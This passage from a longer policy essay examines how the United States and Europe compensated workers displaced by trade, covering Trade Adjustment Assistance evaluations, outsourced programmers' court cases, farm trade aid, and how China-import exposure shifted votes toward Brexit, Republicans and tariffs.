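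| Benefit | Increase per resident | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | 32% |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 | 17% |
| Social Security disability | $8.40 | 15% |
| Federal income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 | 12% |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 | 6% |
| Unemployment benefit | $3.42 | 6% |
| TAA | $0.23 | 0.4% |
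| All transfers, including others | $57.73 | 100% |

For every extra dollar of TAA, these places received roughly $37 more in disability payments and $79 more in medical benefits. These ratios are rough because the estimates for TAA and medical benefits are too imprecise to rule out zero. TAA data also exist only by state, so the researchers had to divide them among local areas. The rise in disability payments is much more certain. TAA did respond to imports, growing by about 15%, more than any other benefit in percentage terms. But TAA spending was only about $2 per American in 2007, compared with about $300 for disability insurance and $2,500 for medical programs.

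These figures count money paid into an area rather than to displaced workers, so some of the disability payments may have gone to people who had never worked in a factory. Still, the pattern suggests that the main public response to Chinese imports came from programs Congress had designed for illness, old age and poverty. Disability insurance supports people for a long time, but only if they are unable to work, so it does little to get anyone into a new job.

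Together, these benefits replaced only a small part of what people lost. For the same $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while total transfers rose by about $113 per worker, making up at most about a fifth of the loss. The losses also lasted much longer than TAA allowances, which ended after 130 weeks at most. Import competition from China levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment and income per person were still lower in the more exposed places in 2019.

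### Did TAA help the workers it reached?

In the best-known evaluation, done for the Labor Department, the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates found that TAA left participants worse off. They matched participants from groups certified in 2005 and 2006 with unemployed people who were not eligible for TAA but had similar ages, schooling, former jobs, earnings and home areas, then followed both sets of people for about four years. They could not assign aid at random because the law entitled every eligible worker to it.

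Participants were much more likely to receive training (66%, against 27% of the comparison group). They worked and earned less during the first two years, as one would expect of people in classrooms, and never clearly overtook the comparison group. In the fourth year they earned $3,300 less than the comparison group as a whole, and about the same as those in it who had used up their unemployment benefits. D'Amico and Schochet report a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants bore about half of this loss, mostly through lost earnings.

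This finding may be too gloomy. About half the trainees finished their courses after the 2008 recession had begun, while more of the comparison group had found work before it. About half of all participants took the allowance without any TAA-funded training, and they did worse than the trainees. Matching also cannot remove differences that researchers do not observe. If workers with poor prospects were more likely to sign up, TAA could look harmful even if it did some good.

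Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so two similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions largely by luck. Hyman linked the petitions to census records on about 300,000 workers and compared workers whose investigators were lenient with those whose investigators were strict. Workers with TAA gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. Around a third of the gain came from higher wages, and most of the rest came from being employed more of the time.

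The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was brief, so Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. Where unemployment was highest, TAA also made workers more likely to change industry and to move to another labour market. Hyman estimates the return on the program's costs at 0% to 9.1% a year and regards this as a lower bound.

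The recession and hidden differences between the matched groups are more likely reasons for the two studies' different results than the short four-year follow-up. Hyman's gains were largest early in the decade, yet the Mathematica researchers saw none in year four. Hyman's design deals better with hidden differences, so it deserves more weight on whether TAA raised earnings. But it measures the effect for borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator mattered. Workers with an obvious case may have gained more or less.

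Wage insurance, a smaller part of TAA, has the most encouraging results. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job received half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A welder who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above the age limit with those just below it, who could not claim. According to Equitable Growth's summary of their 2024 study, eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, but the effect then faded to zero. Eligibility also raised total earnings over four years by $18,000. The program brought in more revenue than it cost.

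The incentives probably explain part of the contrast. Workers in training had to stay out of full-time work to keep the TAA allowance, whereas wage insurance paid only those who had found a job. But few TAA participants used wage insurance. In 2021, 11% received it and 51% received training. The study covers only workers around the age of 50, so it does not show how well wage insurance would work for a 30-year-old.

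### Why was it so weak?

TAA grew and shrank with the politics of trade deals more than with the number of jobs lost. Congress created or expanded the program alongside new powers to negotiate lower tariffs in 1962, 1974 and 2002, and added workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada when it approved NAFTA. One of the program's aims, according to Richardson's *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974*, was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". Free traders therefore had reason to support the aid when they needed votes, but less reason afterwards. The seven years without a single approval came just after the government had secured its tariff powers. In the 2010s, as support for new trade deals collapsed, there was less reason to offer aid in return for votes. The exception was the 2009 expansion, which Congress passed as part of a recession stimulus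 and which expired within two years.

Unions fought harder against imports than for TAA, since a steelworker would rather keep a job than be retrained for a worse one. Their coolness was also at least partly a result of the program's failure. Meany called TAA indispensable in 1962, but by 1973, after years in which the government had approved hardly anyone, he was dismissing it as "burial insurance". Unions still filed many of the petitions, and most workers who heard of TAA heard of it from their union, co-workers or employer. Car workers were strongly organised, but the department still rejected most of their claims in 1981.

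Conservative opposition did more direct damage. The Reagan administration cut TAA approvals and benefits and proposed to abolish the program, and the second Trump administration has proposed to finish winding it down. Some of the conservative criticism was well founded. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, an article for the Cato Institute's journal, James Dorn objected that workers in heavily unionised industries used TAA as income during temporary layoffs, and the surveys from the 1970s support this. In a Heritage Foundation report, also titled *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Muhlhausen (2013) used the Mathematica results to argue that the program was costly and did not work. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, though Hyman's study has since weakened the argument. But Muhlhausen also rejected wage insurance as "handouts", even though it rewards people for going back to work.

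A fairer complaint is that TAA drew an arbitrary line between workers who lost jobs to imports and those who lost them for other reasons. Investigators had to separate the effects of imports from those of new technology, recession and bad management, which the Heritage Foundation's *TAA Reform Is Not Enough* calls difficult and slow. The Office of Technology Assessment asked whether someone who loses a job to imports needs more help than a neighbour who loses one to automation. Richard Nixon in 1973 and Reagan in the 1980s proposed replacing TAA with help for all displaced workers. Supporters answered that the government had chosen freer trade and therefore owed something to the people hurt by that choice, whoever they were. Members of both parties in Congress accepted this argument in the 1980s.

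Officials' low regard for factory workers could explain the neglect of the 1960s and the tiny sums that reached the towns hit by Chinese imports. But it cannot explain why the department certified 81% of applicants in one year and 14% in the next, when the applicants were still largely manual workers and only the administration had changed. It is also hard to reconcile with the existence of TAA, which gave displaced factory workers an entitlement that a typist who lost a job to a word processor never had. By 2022 the program's opponents did not need a majority to end it, because the law already contained an end date and the program would lapse unless Congress acted.

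## Were programmers, farmers and office clerks treated differently?

In the early 2000s, American companies began moving programming work to India, Mexico and Canada. Programmers lost jobs to foreign competition as factory workers had, but the Labor Department kept most of them out of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The Trade Act of 1974 covered workers whose firm produced an "article", and the department counted software as an article only if the firm delivered it on a physical object such as a CD.

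### The programmers' cases

Three groups of programmers challenged the department in the Court of International Trade, the federal court that reviews TAA decisions:

| | EDS, Ohio | IBM, New Jersey | Computer Sciences, Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work went | Mexico | Canada and India | India |
| Petition | December 2002 | November 2002 | September 2003 |
| First refusal | February 2003 | March 2003 | October 2003 |
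| Refusals in all | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Certification | March 2006 | May 2006 | March 2006 |

Programmers at Electronic Data Systems (EDS) in Fairborn, Ohio, wrote and maintained financial software, mostly for one client. They usually sent it by e-mail or installed it on a mainframe that the client could access remotely. The department argued that designing software was a service, and that software became an article only when a firm copied it in bulk onto disks or tapes and sold it widely. It also argued that a program written for one client was unique, so no import could meet the law's requirement of being "like or directly competitive" with it.

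Judge Judith Barzilay of the U.S. Court of International Trade rejected this reasoning in *Former Employees of Electronic Data Systems Corp. v. U.S. Secretary of Labor* (2005). The customs service had ruled in 1998 that software sent electronically was merchandise, though exempt from duty. The International Trade Commission, which handles complaints about unfair imports, treated software as an article however it entered the country. The Labor Department had never asked what EDS made for its other clients, so it could not know that all the software was unique.

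The 126 IBM petitioners had worked for AT&T until it transferred them to IBM, which then sent their jobs abroad. One of them, James Fusco, argued that software differs from a service because customers can use it when the programmer isn't there. The Labor Department did not address this argument. It had based its refusal mainly on Fusco's brief description of the work and a telephone call with an IBM lawyer, and its file contained no completed questionnaire from the company. In *Former Employees of IBM Corp. v. United States Sec'y of Labor* (2005), Judge Barzilay of the U.S. Court of International Trade called this a "shockingly thin record". The judge also noted that the department had certified software workers at Ericsson and other firms that shipped their programs on CDs. Programmers who lost the same work to the same country could therefore get different decisions depending on whether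 their employer shipped the software on CDs.

The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2006) lists the Labor Department's changing reasons for denying assistance to the company's former workers. The department first found that the workers had made no article. It then accepted that they made software but denied that the company had moved production abroad or imported competing software. Next it pointed out that the software was still stored and copied in the United States and that packing had not moved to India. Finally it returned to its claim that there was no article. In January 2006 Judge Nicholas Tsoucalas called the demand that software be on a physical medium "arbitrary and capricious", according to CRN's *In A Reversal, Feds Says Outsourced Programmers Are Eligible For Assistance*.

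Two months later, the department changed its policy to treat software products as articles "regardless of their method of transfer", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Notice of Revised Determination On Remand* for IBM. But it still refused to certify workers who provided services. Network Computing's *Feds Relent, Give Benefits To Programmers Who Lose Jobs To Offshoring* (2006) predicted that accountants and legal researchers would remain excluded because the department regarded most of their output as a service.

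Another case before the U.S. Court of International Trade comes close to a natural experiment. Some employees of the oil company Amoco lost their jobs after its 1998 merger with British Petroleum, and the department certified them for aid in 1999. Their colleagues kept their jobs at first, but BP then outsourced their unit to the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose consulting business IBM later bought. When IBM laid them off in late 2003, the department refused them aid. Their education and occupation had probably changed little, but they now worked for a firm that sold services instead of oil.

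These cases are evidence against the idea that officials favour professionals. The IBM programmers waited four years from layoff to certification, whereas factory workers in the late 1970s typically waited 14 to 16 months for their first payment. The department may have felt less urgency because programmers could find other work, with unemployment in information technology below 3% in 2006. Professional skills may have helped the programmers argue their case, but they still needed lawyers to obtain benefits that a furniture worker could get without going to court.

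### Offshoring becomes an election issue

Politicians were much quicker to notice programmers' job losses than to help. When Gregory Mankiw, President Bush's chief economic adviser, called offshoring "just a new way of doing international trade" in February 2004, even Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, rebuked him. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, attacked "Benedict Arnold" companies that moved jobs abroad. But according to *States Stung by Work Sent Overseas* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2004), he conceded that offshoring was inevitable and proposed mainly to end the tax rules that rewarded it. *The Offshoring of American Government* (Zuckerman, 2008) reports that references to outsourcing in four major newspapers more than tripled during the campaign.

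In March 2004 the Senate voted 70 to 26 for an amendment by Christopher Dodd of Connecticut to stop federal contractors from moving government-funded work abroad. Datamation's *Senate Blocks Anti-Offshoring Measures* explains why so many senators could accept it. The ban did not apply to work sent to any of the 28 countries in a World Trade Organization agreement on government purchasing, and it allowed waivers for defence and homeland security. It would take effect only if the Commerce Department showed it would not harm the economy. India was not part of the agreement, so in principle the ban still covered the best-known destination for programming work.

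Congress did enact one narrower limit, the Thomas-Voinovich amendment, in its 2004 spending law. It barred contractors from moving abroad any work they took over from a federal agency's own staff. According to SourcingMag, the rule applied only to competitions for such work that agencies paid for out of that year's budget. It did not protect programmers at IBM or EDS, which were free to send private clients' work anywhere.

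Compensation did no better. On May 4, 2004, the Senate considered an amendment by Ron Wyden of Oregon to open TAA to service workers. Its text in the Congressional Record (2004) shows how generous it was:

- It covered employees of service firms and of public agencies.
- It doubled the yearly limit on training money from $220 million to $440 million.
- It lowered the minimum age for wage insurance from 50 to 40.
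- It let service workers who had lost jobs since November 2002 apply.

The amendment exceeded the Senate's budget limits, so it needed 60 votes, and it failed. On the day of the vote, Fitzgerald, Schaefer and Kersey (2004) argued in a Heritage Foundation paper, *More Trade, Less Assistance*, that the amendment was an empty gesture because service workers could already get similar help from other programs. They also warned that it would delay the tax bill Wyden had attached it to, prolonging European tariffs on American exports. The first objection would also have applied to factory workers, who could use the same programs, but Congress had given them TAA as well.

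State legislators concentrated on their own governments' contracts, some of which had moved public services abroad. Californians who called the state's welfare hotline in 2004 reached a worker in India if they chose English and one in Mexico if they chose Spanish. Lawmakers in more than 40 states introduced over 200 bills on offshoring that year, but only five became law. They introduced about 190 more in 2005 and 2006, and ten passed, three of which only set up study commissions. Tennessee's 2004 law allowed officials to prefer bidders who kept the work in the United States, but by mid-2007 they had not used it.

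New Jersey went furthest, banning offshore work on state contracts after a contractor moved the state's welfare call centre to India. Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed five such bills in California, and Mitt Romney vetoed one in Massachusetts because it could raise costs, according to USA Today. Other governors restricted offshoring themselves. Indiana's governor, for example, cancelled a $15.2 million contract with the Indian firm Tata to upgrade the computers of the agency that helps unemployed people find work, although Tata's bid had been about $8 million below the next lowest.

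The speeches and bills of 2004 partly support the class explanation. But the state laws protected call-centre clerks at least as much as programmers, and most of the bills failed. Employers also opposed the programmers' interests. The companies that lobbied on the Senate tax bill included Microsoft and Intel, which had operations abroad and wanted to pay less tax on foreign profits.

### Service workers gain TAA, then lose it

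Congress opened Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to service workers and public employees in 2009, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Side-by-Side Comparison of TAA Program Benefits*. A bank clerk whose job moved to the Philippines could then claim the same aid as a machinist.

But the 2009 law set a date for the program to return to its older, narrower rules. It did so in 2011 and 2014, and Congress later restored the wider version both times. According to the Labor Department, Congress added such dates mainly to make the program look cheaper in official budget estimates. The narrower rules returned for a third time in July 2021, and Congress did not reverse them before TAA closed a year later.

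Service workers made up about 30% of the workers certified for the program in fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2021, the freight-industry journal AJOT reported that the Labor Department expected 48,000 people, most of them in services, to lose eligibility over the following year. The department noted that the service sector employed many women and people of colour. Democrats blamed Republicans for the lapse. Another reason was that President Biden was not seeking new trade deals that the aid could help to pass.

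The exclusion did not divide workers by professional status. Under the 2006 policy, a programmer could still claim to produce an article, but an accountant, a claims clerk or a call-centre worker could not. Service workers gained access when the law changed and lost it when that change expired, while their social class stayed much the same.

### Farmers got cheques within months

In 2018, China and other countries answered President Trump's tariffs with tariffs on American farm products. China's duty on soybeans took effect on July 6. By July 24 the Department of Agriculture had promised farmers up to $12 billion. It opened applications in early September and made the first payments within weeks.

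The Department of Agriculture paid farmers $8.6 billion for 2018 and announced up to $14.5 billion more for 2019, according to *USDA Market Facilitation Program*, a letter from the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. The total of about $23 billion would have funded Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for 36 years at its 2021 budget of $633.6 million. In December 2025, during a new round of tariff disputes, the department announced another $12 billion, which was also meant to offset higher production costs, and planned to pay most of it by the end of February 2026. The $12 billion was 22 times TAA's last budget before it closed, $540 million for fiscal year 2022.

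The farm payments look less lavish per recipient. German, in *GAO Report Details How Trade Aid Payments Were Distributed*, gives a total of $14.4 billion for 643,965 farming operations in 2019, or about $22,000 each. TAA's 2021 budget comes to roughly $27,000 for each of the 23,400 workers who took part in fiscal year 2020. But those workers had lost their jobs, not just income, and much of TAA's budget went to training, while farmers could spend their payments as they liked. The bigger difference was that most farmers who grew an eligible crop could collect, but few workers who lost jobs to imports ever entered TAA.

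The government could pay farmers quickly because it already had the money, offices and records. The Department of Agriculture did not need a new law because it drew on the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body from the 1930s that can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury. The department's Farm Service Agency had local offices across the country and years of records on who grew what. Officials could estimate the national damage to a crop and then pay each farmer by output or acreage. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), by contrast, required a separate investigation for each group of workers.

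This speed led to errors. GAO found that corn growers received about $3 billion more in 2019 than the department's estimate of their losses, while growers of soybeans, sorghum and cotton received less than their estimated losses. The department's auditors found that it had sent more than $800 million improperly, including to people who did not qualify, according to News From The States. The government accepted some overpayments in order to pay farmers quickly, whereas it usually accepted delays for factory workers in order to avoid overpaying them.

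Farmers also had political advantages. Their organisations have dealt with the same agencies and congressional committees for decades, and many farmers live in states that matter in presidential elections. Trump courted them and told a crowd in Omaha in October 2020 that they were better off with government payments. Farmers also had a strong claim to compensation because the government had provoked the retaliation. That claim was not enough on its own, since foreign governments also put tariffs on American manufactured goods, yet TAA did not cover factory workers whose firms lost exports.

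Both groups in this comparison faced the same trade war, and business owners did much better than employees. The same was true on farms, where payments went to producers with a stake in the crop, while hired hands who lost hours when soybean prices fell received nothing. Income and education do not explain the pattern well, since many farmers have no degree and some earn less than a unionised car worker. But farmers had property that officials could count and an agency whose job was to support them.

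### Department stores, secretaries and coal mines

Shop and office workers have lost far more jobs than coal miners but received far less attention. American department stores lost about half a million jobs between 2001 and 2017. The economist Paul Krugman calculated in a 2017 New York Times column, *Why Don't All Jobs Matter?*, that this was about eighteen times the loss in coal mining over the same period. More than 1.6 million secretarial jobs, almost 40% of the total, disappeared between 2000 and 2020, according to the 2020 Wall Street Journal article *The Vanishing Executive Assistant*. Coal mining employed only about 50,000 people in 2016, down from about 175,000 in the mid-1980s.

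Yet both main candidates in the 2016 election courted miners. Hillary Clinton proposed a $30 billion plan for coal communities, and Trump promised to bring the jobs back. Congress has since paid for development and retraining grants in coal regions. In 2019 it used Treasury money to rescue the pension fund of the United Mine Workers, the miners' union. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to open more federal land to coal mining and to help keep coal-fired power stations running. Neither party offered comparable help to department-store staff or secretaries.

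Krugman suggested several reasons. A mine, unlike most shops, can support a whole town. Politicians can blame environmental regulators for the decline of mining, even though cheap natural gas and better machinery caused much of it. And miners are mostly white men, while nearly all secretaries and most department-store sales staff are women.

Gender may well matter, but we cannot tell how much from this comparison. Miners also had a strong union with a pension fund to save, and they lived close together in states such as West Virginia and Pennsylvania. Secretaries' jobs disappeared gradually in every city, often when employers did not replace someone who retired. Some former shop workers could move to warehouses or other shops, while miners had fewer employers nearby. The miners' class is evidence against the theory that officials help people like themselves, because miners are blue-collar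 and few legislators know mining at first hand.

Despite the attention, fewer people worked in coal mining at the end of Trump's first term than at the start. Miners, unlike secretaries, won money for pensions and for their regions, but both groups lost jobs.

### Europe: one fund for everyone, and an early start for office staff

The European Union has had a fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, since 2007. Like TAA, it began with workers who had lost jobs because of changes in world trade. The EU soon added the financial crisis as a cause, and a 2021 regulation opened the fund to large layoffs whatever the cause, explicitly including automation. A government can normally apply when one company and its suppliers lay off at least 200 people within four months. The fund pays most of the cost of training, job-search help and support for new businesses, but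 it does not replace ordinary unemployment benefit.

Unlike the American program, the fund has never distinguished between workers who produce goods and those who provide services. Finland applied for help for laid-off computer programmers in 2015 and for retail workers in 2017, after a department-store chain had collapsed. Both groups qualified under the same rules, so such programs can cover service workers. American programmers and shop workers were excluded because Congress had written its law with factories in mind.

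But the fund is small. Its yearly ceiling for the whole EU was €186 million in 2021, in 2018 prices, and governments cut this to €30 million in 2024. Its threshold also suits a factory or large office that closes on a known date. If a thousand firms each decided not to replace a secretary who left, that would probably never trigger an application.

Sweden is the clearest case of white-collar workers getting help first. In 1974 the employers' confederation and a group of white-collar unions set up a job-security council, TRR, for office and professional staff in private firms. Employers pay for it through a small levy on wages. A laid-off worker gets a personal adviser and help with training, and some receive a supplement to unemployment benefit. Most blue-collar workers in private firms had no similar council until 2004.

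Unequal concern among politicians does not explain this gap well, because employers and unions created the councils by agreement. White-collar staff thought the public employment service was better suited to manual workers. Blue-collar unions already had an agreement that gave older workers a lump sum when they lost their jobs. These unions also relied more on seniority rules and the state's large training programs, so they may have had less reason to ask for a council. The Swedish state has narrowed the gap since 2022 by providing basic support of this kind to workers whose employers have no collective agreement.

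TRR served clerical workers as well as engineers and managers. American secretaries rarely have a union, and nobody negotiated anything similar for them. The Swedish example suggests that office workers, even those without degrees, can get early and lasting help when they are organised.

### What differs besides class

None of these comparisons changes the workers' class and leaves everything else the same:

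| Comparison | What is similar | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers and factory workers under TAA | Work moved abroad; same law and department | The wording of the law; chances of finding new work |
| Amoco staff laid off before and after outsourcing | Original employer; probably occupation and education | The employer's industry; the year |
| Farmers and factory workers hit by retaliation | The trade war that caused the loss | Ownership; an existing agency; lobbying; location |
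| Miners and secretaries | Long decline, largely through technology | Gender; union; location; someone to blame |
| Swedish office and manual workers | Country and period | Union strategy; existing severance pay |

The Amoco comparison comes closest to holding class constant, and the department's decision still changed. But it covers only a few people, and the law or its interpretation may have changed between 1999 and 2003. The comparison between farmers and factory workers involves far more money, but it doesn't separate the effect of ownership from those of location and lobbying.

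The results still suggest that officials' sympathy for their own class was not the main influence. If it had been, American programmers should have been among the first to get help and coal miners among the last. Instead, the programmers had to sue for a benefit that Congress had designed for factory workers, while miners got a pension rescue. Secretaries got almost nothing, as all four explanations predict. The groups that did best, American farmers and Swedish office staff, could use an institution or bargaining arrangement that already existed when the losses came.

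## How did trade losses change votes and bring tariffs?

Factory workers had no agency like the Department of Agriculture to pay them quickly, but they and their neighbours could vote. The places that lost the most jobs to Chinese imports swung towards Republican presidential candidates. In 2018, about a decade after most of those jobs had gone, a Republican president put tariffs on Chinese goods.

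### From imports to votes

A town that lost its furniture factories may also be older, whiter and more rural than the rest of the country, and might have moved to the right anyway. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the part of the swing that imports caused. They measured local exposure as the share of the American market that China gained in each product, averaged over all local jobs. As in *China Syndrome*, they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to filter out changes in American demand. They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican vote, holding constant the size of local manufacturing, the make-up of the population and earlier election results. They were therefore largely comparing factory towns that made what China exported with factory towns that made something else.

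China's average market gain was 0.58 percentage points larger in a county with fairly high exposure (the 75th percentile) than in one with fairly low exposure (the 25th). Each point of exposure added an estimated 1.59 points to the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote between 2000 and 2008, so the more exposed county swung about 0.9 points further toward the Republicans (0.58 × 1.59). If 100,000 people there voted for one of the two main parties, about 900 votes moved from the Democrat to the Republican, which changed the margin by 1,800. Between 2000 and 2016, the difference between the two counties was about one point.

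That effect is small and uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly zero to two points in both periods. A study by Che and colleagues, which covers elections from 1992 to 2008 and measures exposure differently, even found that counties exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats. Voters may have favoured whichever party seemed more critical of trade at the time, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

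A small effect can decide a close election. Autor and colleagues calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency in 2016. But Trump won each state by less than one point, so many other influences of similar size could also have changed the result.

In elections to the House of Representatives, import competition affected which candidates won more than it affected each party's share of the vote. By 2016, a district with high exposure to imports had become about 13 percentage points more likely than one with low exposure to elect a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. This estimate is also imprecise. The effect on the overall Republican vote was small and in some years negative. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in safe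 districts, where extra votes won no seats.

### Brexit and western Europe

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows a similar pattern. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) measured how exposed 167 British regions were to the growth of Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007, based on each region's industries in 1989. They used Chinese sales to the United States to predict Chinese sales to Britain. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (about €140 more in imports per worker over five years), the Leave vote was almost two percentage points higher. Leave won nationally by just under four percentage points.

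In their Welsh example, import exposure was low in Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan and high in the Gwent Valleys, a former industrial area. Their estimates predict that this difference would produce a gap of 4.5 percentage points in the Leave vote. The actual gap was 16 points, so imports account for a little over a quarter of it.

Most debate about the referendum concerned immigration. Leave voters were much more hostile to it than Remain voters, but regions with more immigrants did not vote more for Leave. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018), the published version of the study, found a positive link with the Leave vote only for immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU. Hostility to immigration was higher where Chinese imports had done more damage. Some voters may therefore have blamed immigrants for a decline that began with the loss of local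 industry.

People reacted even if they had not lost a job. Service workers in regions exposed to Chinese manufactured imports leaned towards Leave about as much as other workers did, although the imports did not compete with their work. Retired people were the one notable exception. Voters seem to have responded more to the state of their region than to their own finances, which helps to explain how imports that displaced a small minority could affect a national vote.

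The same researchers studied 76 general elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) found that stronger import competition moved regions towards nationalist parties, and towards the right in general and the radical right in particular. It is puzzling that people who might need unemployment benefit would vote for radical-right parties, since many of these parties wanted lower taxes and less government intervention in the economy at home.

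Colantone and Stanig argue that workers had stopped believing governments would compensate them for losses from trade. After the Second World War, western governments offered voters open trade and generous welfare for those it hurt. But companies and investors can move to countries with low taxes, which makes the welfare harder to fund. Politicians can also promise help to win support for a trade deal and then break the promise. The American record on TAA fits this account well. Workers who doubt they will be compensated may trust a promise of protection more, and a party can add tax cuts to attract middle-class voters who have no stake in tariffs.

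The election results cannot confirm this, because people also vote for radical-right parties over immigration, crime and national identity. These votes could also do little about tariffs, which the EU sets for all its members. When Britain began to set its own tariffs in 2021, it lowered many of them. Import competition therefore changed votes in Europe but led to little trade protection.

### Who reacted?

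American voters responded to similar trade losses in opposite ways, depending on the racial makeup of their county. Autor and colleagues found that trade exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic whites. In the other counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points over the whole period. Those liberals mainly replaced moderate Democrats, so the party gained no seats there.

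In *Gone For Good*, Baccini and Weymouth (2021) examined the difference more directly by counting all manufacturing layoffs, whether caused by imports, machines or something else, and separating them by the workers' race. In 2016 the Democratic vote fell further in counties where more white factory workers had lost their jobs, and held up better where more non-white workers had. They calculate that the Democratic vote would have been 3.6% higher nationally if white layoffs in every county had been as low as in a county at the 25th percentile. This figure needs some caution because it assumes that differences between counties show what would happen if layoffs fell everywhere at once.

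County results cannot show which residents changed their votes, so the researchers also used a survey of about 63,600 people. Where factory layoffs were higher, white people were less likely to vote for Clinton relative to everyone else. Most of this difference came from Black voters. Hispanic and Asian voters did not clearly respond differently from white voters. Men and women responded similarly, although men held nearly four-fifths of manufacturing jobs.

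The size of the losses cannot explain the split, because Black workers held about 10% of manufacturing jobs between 2012 and 2015 but suffered about 13% of the job losses. Baccini and Weymouth argue that some white voters saw the decline of manufacturing as a threat to their group's position in society and turned to a candidate who promised to restore it. In another survey, white people in hard-hit districts were more pessimistic than their non-white neighbours about the economy, the direction of the country and the chance to get ahead, but they did not report worse personal finances.

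These answers are consistent with anxiety about status but do not measure it. A white resident of a declining steel town could think that opportunity had shrunk simply because the mill had closed. Black residents may have agreed and still rejected Trump for other reasons, including what he said about race.

The same difficulty was central to a dispute between two scholars. For *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz used a survey of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. She reported that people whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to move to Trump. Opinions about trade and about China as a threat predicted support for him much better. Mutz took these opinions as signs that white Americans feared for their own standing at home and their country's standing in the world.

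The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) and concluded that economic interests could have mattered at least as much. Someone who opposes trade with China may fear for national prestige, local jobs or both, and the survey could not separate these motives. Morgan is persuasive on this point. Mutz's result on personal finances is also weaker evidence against the economic explanation than it first appears, because the British and American studies both suggest that people vote on what happens around them.

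For policy, the motive may matter less than where the jobs were lost and in which industry. Layoffs in services had no detectable effect on the 2016 vote in any of Baccini and Weymouth's county comparisons. Services include waiters and shop staff as well as clerks, so this result doesn't directly test how office workers' job losses affect elections. But it suggests that factory layoffs mattered politically in a way that most other layoffs did not.

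### The slow road to tariffs

Some legislators responded to import competition long before 2016. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall studied House votes between 1990 and 2010 and found that members from districts hit by Chinese imports became more likely to support protectionist trade bills. According to Autor and colleagues' summary, the shift was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Members did not change how they voted on other subjects, so import competition did not make them more generous towards the unemployed in general.

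These votes did not bring broad tariffs, because members from exposed districts were a minority and both parties' leaders mostly supported open trade. In 2010, for example, the House passed a bill aimed at China's undervalued currency, but the Senate never took it up. When China joined the World Trade Organization, it agreed that the United States could limit sudden surges of Chinese goods for the next 12 years. Presidents had the power to use this safeguard but did so only once, for tyres. Equitable Growth says even a better TAA would not have justified some trade decisions, including the failure to use this safeguard.

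| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | China joins the World Trade Organization |
| 2000–2010 | China's share of world manufacturing exports rises from 4.8% to 15.1% |
| 2009 | President Obama puts a temporary tariff on Chinese tyres |
| 2016 | Candidates from both parties attack China's trade record, and Trump wins |
| 2018 | Trump puts tariffs on steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods |
| 2021–2024 | President Biden keeps most of the tariffs on China and raises some |
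| 2022 | TAA stops taking new applicants |
| 2025 | Trump, in a second term, raises tariffs on goods from nearly every country |

The first broad tariffs on Chinese goods came seventeen years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Resentment in some places began before China joined. Broz, Frieden and Weymouth point out in *Populism in Place* that trade, offshoring and automation had been reducing industrial jobs and wages since at least the 1970s.

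Trade policy changed when a candidate offered voters the tariffs that party leaders had not. Republican leaders had favoured free trade since the 1950s, but by 2016 many of their voters did not. In a Pew survey that year, 53% of people who leaned Republican said free-trade agreements were bad for the country, compared with 34% of those who leaned Democratic. Trump had called for tariffs since the 1980s, so the voters in declining factory towns who helped elect him did not have to persuade him.

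In 2018 Trump raised tariffs under two existing laws that let a president do so without a new vote in Congress. He based the metal tariffs on the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which had created TAA, and the tariffs on China on the Trade Act of 1974, which had widened it.

The tariffs did little for the workers they were meant to protect. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared places by how much protection their industries received in 2018 and 2019, and found no significant rise in employment in the protected places. Foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming, and government payments to farmers offset only part of the loss. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that the tariffs reduced manufacturing employment overall, because retaliation and higher prices for steel and other materials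 outweighed small gains in some protected industries.

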